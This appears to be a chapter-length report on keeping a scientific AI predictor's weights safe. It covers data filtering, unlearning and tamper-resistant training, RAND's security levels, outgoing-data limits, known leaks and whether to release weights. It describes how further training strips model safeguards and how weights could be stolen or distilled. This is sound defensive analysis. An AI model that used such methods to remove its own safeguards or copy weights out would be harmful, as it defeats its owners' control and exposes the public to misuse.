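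A would-be poisoner with a copied model still needs ingredients, equipment and manual skill, none of which the model's probability estimates can supply. The model can replace some expertise, because a patient person can ask it why each step works and what usually goes wrong, but much laboratory skill comes only from practice. These obstacles should stop most individuals. They matter much less to a government or a well-funded group that already has a laboratory and lacks only a few answers, and such groups are also better able to steal the weights. Controls on dangerous materials therefore become more important after a leak, since they still work when the model's own safeguards do not.

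Defenders have the model too. A predictor that could help someone find a flaw in a water system could help the engineers find it first, and there are many more engineers than saboteurs. Defenders' access can limit the harm from a stolen copy where a repair is quick and reaches everyone, as it sometimes does with software. It helps less where the defence is a new drug that takes years to test and manufacture. Defenders may also be at a disadvantage because they use the hosted system, where the guardrail may withhold the predictions they need to prepare, while the thief sees the raw answers. An owner who wants defenders to keep up would have to give some of them access with a looser threshold.

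After a theft, the owner has the advantage of holding an identical copy of what the thief took. The owner's staff can switch off the guardrail on their own premises, ask the questions a thief would probably ask, and warn the people whose systems or products the answers put at risk. They cannot think of every question, and their copy will match the thief's less closely once the thief alters the weights. But they can begin on the day they discover the theft, and their warnings will be most useful if they reach people before the thief has found the materials needed to act on the answers.

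## Whether protection can be trained into the weights

An owner can prepare for theft by making the weights less useful to whoever takes them. Developers have tried three methods. Data exclusion leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. All three methods affect the weights themselves, so a copy keeps whatever protection they give, unlike a guardrail that runs separately on the owner's computers.

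Nearly all the experiments use ordinary language models, because developers who publish weights have the same problem as an owner whose weights leak. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and acknowledge that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of training and data needed to do so.

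### Leaving hazardous data out

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to continue text. The text can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter and measured how much knowledge it kept out of a model.

The researchers wanted models that knew ordinary biology but lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology. Their filter searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. The strict version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small model sorted the suspect documents for the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back.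 The sorting took under 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all the data and others on filtered data. Always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that test the filtered models did about as well as chance, and filtering had not reduced their general knowledge.

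The team next imitated a hostile holder of the weights by training the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, which lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose defences were added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim this is enough. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so they think the main obstacle may be finding good training text. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to compile. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time, and the tests measured factual recall, which is only part of what a weapons project needs. When a prompt supplied the missing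 facts, the filtered models could use them, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack.

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. A page about gardening may contain one sentence on a disease, and the developer must either lose the page or let the sentence through. Models can learn from such stray text, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous field and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

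The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and did slightly worse in biology but no worse in more distant subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

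Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in topic, model size and metric, and O'Brien's team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. In both, filtering withstood retraining better than unlearning did, but how much better is still uncertain.

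How well filtering works also depends on what developers remove. According to Casper and colleagues, its effects seem to last when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, but it seems to fail for niche scientific topics and for habits such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up toxic language almost anywhere. Filtering should therefore suit scientific predictors, whose danger lies in precise knowledge. But a predictor's owner would want to remove a few hazardous topics and keep the rest of the field, which is where filtering looks weakest.

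### The viruses missing from Evo 2

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues applied data exclusion to a scientific model they intended to publish. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9 trillion letters, and the larger version has 40 billion weights. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Genome records normally include the organism's name, so this rule was much easier to apply than a filter for web pages.

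The developers tested the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of viruses excluded from its training data. Its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function, although it made useful predictions of this kind for bacterial and human proteins. When the team tried to make it generate proteins of disease-causing human viruses, the output was effectively random. Brixi and colleagues then released the weights, code and training data, but warned that further training for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

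The exclusion also hinders legitimate science, because Evo 2 gives vaccine researchers and plant pathologists little help with the viruses they study. It also leaves open what someone else could do with a copy. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that outsiders cannot easily judge the abilities of models trained on proprietary or state-controlled data, and that evaluations should allow for what a model might gain from additional biological data. A government that stole a filtered predictor might have such additional data.

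### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering for a developer who has already trained a model. The developer collects one set of texts on the subject the model should forget and another on subjects it should retain. In a method called circuit breaking, further training scrambles the activations produced by the first set and leaves those produced by the second mostly unchanged.

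In tests by O'Brien and colleagues on models with unaltered weights, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and it was better at stopping a model from using facts supplied in a prompt. But further training, even on harmless, unrelated text, quickly weakened it. A laboratory that fine-tuned such a model on its own records could remove the protection without noticing.

The likely reason is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that these techniques obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. One explanation is that later training usually adds a thin wrapper around an ability, and more training can remove the wrapper.

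Unlearning would break a Scientist AI's training rules, just as training it to refuse would. Filtering the training data is easier to reconcile with honesty, because the Predictor can still give the best estimate that the remaining data support.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology to obscure accurate knowledge, and found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone. This method looks even less promising for a Scientist AI, because the false documents would enter its training data as claims that somebody made, and the Predictor is designed to work out which claims are true.

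### Training a model to resist alteration

In tamper-resistant training, the developer often simulates an attacker altering the model, then adjusts the weights so that the alteration achieves as little as possible. Ideally, removing a safeguard would take nearly as many resources as retraining the model from scratch.

Results so far fall well short of this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and none withstood tampering. Claims about new defences also need outside checks. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but that independent testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

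*TamperBench* measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, but a bare Predictor has no refusals to protect. A more useful defence would stop a copy from learning a subject that the owner had excluded from training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes this for language models. The released model is meant to fail to acquire a chosen ability from later data but stay useful for everything else. If this worked on a large predictor, it would make data exclusion much more durable, but nobody has trained one to try it on.

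### Whether a predictor would fill the gap

Removing facts from a predictor becomes less effective as its reasoning improves, because it can better infer them from the facts that remain. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the density and atomic weight of an undiscovered element, later named gallium, from its neighbours in the periodic table. A predictor that had learned all of chemistry except one class of poisons could make similar inferences about those poisons. Bengio and colleagues want their system to answer from partial or indirect evidence by averaging over whatever it has not observed, which would include any facts the owner had removed.

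There is only indirect evidence that models can develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter has approved. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, but they leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way in practice.

Evo 2 is evidence that protection can be trained into the weights. It could not make useful predictions about human viruses, even though it was trained on an enormous range of other genomes, including those of viruses that infect bacteria. But a Scientist AI, unlike Evo 2, is supposed to be able to read virology papers and work through arguments.

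There is also reason to expect some gaps to last. Bengio and colleagues note that the equations of quantum physics take far too much computation to apply to large molecules, so science needs the approximations of chemistry and biology, which take less. A predictor trained without any chemistry would have to rediscover those approximations, whereas one trained without data on a single compound could estimate its properties from similar compounds. So an owner may be able to exclude a whole field but not one hazard within it. Excluding a whole field would be a serious loss for a general scientific tool, and it conflicts with the designers' plan to give the system every existing human theory so that it overlooks none.

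A holder could also supply the missing information along with each question, because a predictor accepts background material as input. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find the missing documents could read them, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring for a capable predictor, which might infer things from ten papers together that its holder could not.

The same ability can help the owner of a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive material and keeping that material in a separate database, which the model uses only when answering trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database. The owner would have to protect both the weights and the database, and the sensitive material would be safe only to the extent that the model could not infer it.

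The claim that a scientific predictor would infer knowledge filtered out of its training data has not been tested. LawZero could partly test it in its planned experiments with small models, by removing a harmless topic from the training data and measuring how much of that topic the Predictor recovers with and without the Explainer's longer chains of reasoning.

### What a gap does to the probabilities

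Suppose 20 of the 100 compounds in a family are toxic, and a filter deletes the records of 15 of them because they look dangerous. The training data then contain 5 toxic compounds out of 85. A predictor trained on this data would put the risk for a new member of the family at about 6% instead of 20%. The predictor would be well calibrated on its training data, but its estimate would be far too low, and a chemist who relied on it could get hurt.

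The error arises because the filter selected records by their result. If the developer had deleted all 100 records, the predictor would have had to estimate the risk from related families, and a good predictor would have given an uncertain estimate rather than a misleading one. Evo 2's developers used this safer kind of exclusion when they removed viruses based on which hosts the viruses infect. A filter that looks for alarming words is more likely to remove the toxic cases and keep the harmless ones.

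The developer could instead tell the predictor that it had deleted 15 toxic compounds from the family. An ideal reasoner would then return to an estimate of 20%. But this correction restores some of the information the filter removed, and an accurate list of every deletion would be a guide to the hazards.

Nobody has measured how filtering training data affects calibration in a scientific predictor. Some of the filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained gave fluent but false medical answers, such as listing cancer among the causes of dry lips. Those were small chat models, and a predictor that lacks the relevant knowledge might instead give a probability close to the average for similar cases. The experiment didn't test whether probabilities would reveal such gaps in knowledge.

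Filtering could also weaken the guardrail's estimates of harm. If the Predictor has never learned that a substance is poisonous, it may work out how to make the substance without recognizing that the answer could be harmful. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A guardrail with the same weakness could block an entire field but would be bad at identifying the dangerous questions within it. The owner could run the guardrail on a second, unfiltered Predictor, but would have to protect that model from theft as well.

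### Narrow predictors

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving scientists predictors that specialize in one field, which would also limit the knowledge a stolen model contains. Most investigations stay within one field, so such a predictor may be enough for many scientists. An owner could train a general predictor and then produce narrow ones from it by distillation, a technique outsiders can also use to copy a model without permission. To make a predictor for dam engineers, software would generate many questions about concrete and soil, the general model would assign probabilities to the answers, and a new network would learn to reproduce them. Ideally, the new network would keep the general model's skill with unfamiliar cases but contain no knowledge from outside its field.

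This has two advantages over filtering. The developer chooses what to put in, and checking that is easier than checking whether a filter has caught everything dangerous on the internet. The probabilities should also be more accurate. In the example of the 100 compounds, the general model was trained on all the records, so a narrow model would learn the correct 20% from it.

The evidence is thin, however. Bengio and colleagues propose the idea but do not test it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept that used distillation to suppress chosen abilities, but its models had at most 500 million weights and faced no more than 500 steps of hostile training. It is also unclear how much a narrow model would learn from outside its field. The general model draws on all its training when it answers a question about soil, so its answers could pass on some knowledge from other fields.

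A thief who took the dam predictor could find out which dams are likely to fail, which would help a saboteur, but would learn little about poisons. Training it on other subjects would give the thief little advantage over starting with any open-weight model of similar size. A stolen toxicology predictor would be far worse, because it would contain much of the general model's most dangerous knowledge, probably in a smaller file that needs less computing power to run. Narrowing a model therefore protects the public only if its field is fairly harmless, and an owner would still have to keep predictors for hazardous fields on its own computers.

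The general model would also still exist. Its owner could delete it after distilling the narrow ones, but would need it again to cover a new field, update the existing models, or answer questions that cross several fields. Any guardrail for a dam predictor would also need a model that knows about people, because the predictor can't estimate what a user would do with its answers. Training a full-scale model is expensive, so few owners would delete one and train it again later. But narrow models would reduce the number of people who need access to the general one. An engineering firm could run the dam predictor on its own machines, and the owner could keep the general model on computers that no customer can reach.

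## Keeping the weights from being stolen

Weight security means preventing anyone from copying the weights without permission. Even computers that no customer can reach have administrators and suppliers, and they must still receive questions and send answers. An intruder who uses a hosted model through a stolen account must still get each answer past the guardrail, and the owner can close the account, but neither limit applies to an intruder who has copied the weights. Despite its headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights. People can also copy a model by querying it, without stealing the weights. American security agencies warned about this practice in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

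*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why thieves would want the weights in particular. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run the model, someone with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), and they might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

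The weight file is also easier to guard than the ideas behind it. The think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways in which an attacker might get closer to the weights. The list has nine classes:

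- running unauthorised code
- misusing genuine passwords and accounts
- undermining the system that checks permissions
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten second copy
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting data
- entering the building
- tampering by suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring staff

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. RAND combined the experts' views on how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

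| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
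| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels, and strength in one class of defence does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software, for example, does not protect a model if a technician accepts a bribe. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A laboratory with good passwords and prompt updates could therefore reach SL2 and still lose its model to an angry employee.

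These levels are based on expert judgement, not on trials of finished systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the latter are right, an owner can at best delay the theft of a model that such a state badly wants.

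### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange, because an owner cannot add them quickly after finding that a model is dangerous.

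RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is good enough to build SL5 centres that only run trained models. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 judgement but compatible with it, because the earlier judgement concerned internet-connected systems built from off-the-shelf products. The new design has limited connectivity, fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges others to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

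These restrictions could be less of a problem for a scientific predictor than for most commercial models. A chemist who will spend six weeks on an experiment can wait an hour for a probability, and the Scientist AI's Predictor has no memory to update between questions. Training would be much harder to do in such a centre, because researchers constantly change their code while developing a model.

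Less ambitious standards may be more useful to a research project. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in July 2026 at which RAND was to present an SL3 standard alongside the task force's SL5 work, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST has also published a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security.

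RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's framework for securing weights to cover research methods. It lists 44 ways to steal these methods, some of which an insider could pass on in a brief conversation. Bengio and colleagues have published the design of the Scientist AI, so a rival already knows much of the method. The rival would lack the money to train a full-scale model, but would not need it if it stole the weights.

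### People, hardware and tests

An owner cannot protect copies it has lost track of, so RAND recommends that even an SL2 organisation keep all its weights on a few monitored systems. Most staff only need to query, test or fine-tune the model, which they can do through software that does not let them read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces would make the choice easier.

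Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in an enclave, an isolated part of the network where only approved, cryptographically signed code can run. They sort staff into five levels of sensitivity. The organisation runs basic checks on people at the lowest level, and interviews those at the highest level and their referees. Two people must approve critical operations, and some restrictions continue after a person leaves. The task force doubts that a private organisation can vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, and lists this as an open question.

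Confidential computing, the technique behind the secure enclave in the hospital example, protects the weights while the model is in use and lets the processor prove that it is running approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready in 2024, and the chips available in March 2026 still fell short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who can physically attack the chip. New security features take years to develop, so owners need to request them early. A large AI company can do that, but a chipmaker has little reason to redesign a product for one small nonprofit.

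Outside testers can find weaknesses that the owner's staff have missed. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite team, showing it the system's design and code, and letting it act as a malicious employee. At SL4, RAND recommends that the owner also try to get the weights out of its own systems. In September 2026 the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI as part of security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Reaching code is different from reaching weights, but few research projects can spend as much on security as OpenAI.

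### A limit on outgoing data

The sheer size of a large model makes another defence possible. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

At 1 gigabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

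An owner can therefore install hardware that limits how fast data may leave the enclave. The limit holds even if an intruder has taken control of the software undetected. If stealing the weights takes three months, the owner has that long to discover the theft, though the limit won't stop a theft that goes unnoticed throughout. A slow connection is also easier to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible at the data speeds AI uses, but a megabit a second is slow enough to inspect closely.

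RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some thought them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate users. The burden depends partly on what the model produces, and it is light for a scientific predictor because its outputs are small. If each answer is a probability with an explanation trace of about 1,500 words, or 10,000 bytes, a limit of 1 megabit a second allows 12.5 answers a second, more than a million a day. A service that generated video would reach the same limit almost immediately.

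Compression weakens this defence. The 93 days assume one byte per weight, but developers often round weights to fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of accuracy. The copy would take 46 days at four bits per weight and 23 days at two, though two-bit rounding would probably damage the model more. Rounding could also harm a predictor's calibration, and a thief might not know by how much. The owner should base the limit on the smallest copy still worth stealing, not on the size of the stored file. Halving the limit would bring the time for the four-bit copy back to 93 days.

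A small model needs a much stricter limit on outgoing data. A predictor with 10 billion weights, the upper end of the size LawZero plans for its first experiments, takes up 10 gigabytes at one byte per weight. At 1 megabit a second, the weights could leave in 22 hours. A limit of 10 kilobits a second would stretch that to 93 days, but it would allow only one answer of 10,000 bytes every eight seconds. That might be enough for a single laboratory, but it would not be enough for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and that owners otherwise need other controls.

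The same arithmetic is a reason to control which programs run inside the enclave. If anyone with access could distil the large model into a small one there, the large model's size would do little to prevent theft. Requiring approval for every program makes such distillation much harder.

### What developers claim and what the law requires

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), but most such commitments remain voluntary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted a security standard meant to stop most non-state attackers. The measures included early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company.

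In its 2026 work on know-how, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to its lower levels. IAPS's *After Mythos* judges that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. If so, most of them have not fully reached SL3. It is hard to know, because companies have good reasons to keep their security details secret, and IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centres that an auditor could check them against.

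Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice, which Özcan and colleagues describe as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls on developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of security.

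A scientific predictor could fall outside both laws. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A nonprofit could hold weights as dangerous as a company's and have no specific duty under either law to protect them.

### Known leaks

By late 2026 no leading laboratory had publicly confirmed that intruders had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Both leaks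 came from people to whom the developer had given access, so neither required a break-in at the developer.

Companies that host other people's models are targets too. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed that hackers had used Fireworks credentials to enter customer accounts. In some cases they accessed partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. This does not prove that they copied the models. Later that month, an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that Fireworks uses and reached tens of thousands of files.

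No theft of weights from a leading laboratory has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and the most advanced intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone finds them.

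### A predictor with a small budget or several owners

LawZero had raised about $35 million when Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, and the attacker in the SL5 draft can spend nearly 30 times that on one operation. Buying the right security products can't make up for that difference. RAND advises organisations with small security budgets to rely on established products and cloud providers, because security they build themselves is more likely to introduce weaknesses than to fix them. They should then get the basics right everywhere before paying for specialised measures.

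A nonprofit could probably reach SL2 this way. It could also adopt some of the cheaper measures from higher levels, such as giving very few people access, requiring two of them to approve any copy, and setting a low limit on outgoing data. It could not reach SL4 without help. A nonprofit that trained a predictor a state might want to steal would do better to place the weights with a host with stronger security. It would then depend on the host's staff and suppliers, and the Fireworks breaches show that a specialist host's security can also fail.

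Universities face a different problem, because scientists are used to sharing files. Suppose, for illustration, that a university gives the weights to 20 partner laboratories, and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% a year (1 − 0.98²⁰). Every additional holder adds to the risk, and one leak is enough for the university to lose control of the weights. Partners who only want predictions don't need the weights. The university could keep them in one locked machine room, separate from the campus network, and let partners submit queries. For partners who study the model's internals, the university could run their analysis programs itself, as Shevlane proposed.

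A coalition of governments would have more money but also more reasons to make copies. Each member might want the weights in its own country in case the others shut it out. Every site would then need equally good security, because a thief can choose the weakest. The members would also have to share one limit on outgoing data. If five sites each allow 1 megabit a second, together they allow 5 megabits a second, which cuts the time needed to steal the weights from 93 days to about 19.

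Training across several countries would be harder still. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one building and do not allow direct network connections between enclaves, so larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. Today's distributed training methods send huge amounts of data between machines, and the task force thinks training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest security level. This would avoid the problem by leaving one country in charge, which Bengio wants to prevent.

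The coalition could instead train and run the model at a single site and give every member the right to query it. It could divide the decryption key among the members so that no government could unlock a stored copy alone. Inspectors from several countries could watch the building, and changes to the approved software could require their joint consent. The host government would still control the land, electricity supply and police. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect from a state willing to use its power on its own territory, and its list of threats includes a military takeover. The other members could make such a seizure less useful by keeping their parts of the key abroad and requiring them at every restart. If the power were cut, the host would then be left with an encrypted file.

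## Deciding whether to release the weights

An owner that can protect the weights may still choose to publish them, as developers of capable language models often do. Publishing is a bigger step for a scientific predictor, because every downloaded copy would lack the guardrail from the first day. There is still a serious case for open weights, and parts of it apply especially to science.

### What open weights offer

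Scientists need to be able to repeat one another's results, and a laboratory with the weights can run exactly the same model in ten years, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. Without releasing the weights, a developer can offer something similar by keeping old versions of a hosted model running unchanged and leaving an encrypted copy with a national archive that could take over the service. That would satisfy most researchers, provided the developer keeps its commitment to maintain the old versions and somebody pays for the computers.

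Open weights also let anyone audit a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research requires the weights. White-box access on the owner's computers could support much of this work. But owners are unlikely to invite their harshest critics, so an independent body would have to choose the auditors.

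A drug company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to show a supplier which compounds it is studying. A secure enclave could give the company much the same privacy without requiring the model's owner to hand over the weights. Because the enclave also hides the company's questions from the owner, it suits only customers the owner already trusts.

Open models can also spread the benefits of AI more widely, partly because they are cheap. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both solved every time. Toh and Jain add that people can adapt open models to poorly served languages and fields. Many of these users only want answers, though, and a subsidised API with fine-tuning would serve them nearly as well. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies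 of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to infer those effects from research on open science and open-source software.

Open weights also limit the developer's power. A company that alone holds a powerful predictor can raise its price, refuse to serve critics or cut off a country. Publishing the weights ends that control over the current model, but not over its successor, which only an organisation with billions to spend can train. Access to the current model also remains unequal, since someone with a thousand times as many computers can run a thousand times as many queries.

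A hosted model with deep research access could serve most auditors and most scientists who want to repeat a result, but its users would still be subject to the owner's observation and decisions. A hospital or a small country may want open weights to avoid both, but a poisoner may want them for the same reason.

### Marginal risk

People who favour a release often argue that it adds little danger because the same help is available elsewhere. The danger it adds is its marginal risk:

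marginal risk = probability of harm if the owner releases − probability of harm if the owner does not

This comparison is sensible because a model that only repeats a handbook of poisons adds almost nothing if every library already has the handbook. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The report also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act as they become more capable.

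If each release is judged only by the risk it adds, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10%, and a review board approves any release that adds less than 15%. The board would approve every model. After 20 releases, the number would be 6.7 times as large (1.1²⁰), though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

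A release policy could instead limit the total, as Bengio and colleagues do for a deployed Scientist AI, by measuring every model against what was available on a fixed date. Competing developers in different countries would then have to share the permitted total, and no body has the authority to divide it among them.

A moving baseline also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and kept its weights private. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks at about the same time. Those benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, but if R1 had been equally dangerous, publishing Opus 4's weights would have carried almost no marginal risk.

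The baseline for judging what a scientific predictor adds is already high. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best general models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. A predictor might add reliability more than new facts. Suppose a language model proposes ten ways round a technical obstacle and only one works. Someone who tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average, while someone with a good predictor may need only one or two. A test of whether a model knows dangerous facts would not measure this difference.

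### How much time withholding buys

Marginal risk depends on what other developers have published, so an owner who withholds a model needs to know how soon an open one will match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, and the average gap of 8 points is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's estimate covers only cyber attacks. The lag varies with the task:

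| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks on computer networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| AISI | Cyber tests of open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

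The furniture result comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI found its longest lag for a 2026 model in tests that include a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had in November 2025. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

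Taken at face value, these figures mean that withholding an ordinary frontier model keeps its abilities away from anonymous users for four to seven months. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. It is long enough to repair many software flaws but too short to develop most vaccines.

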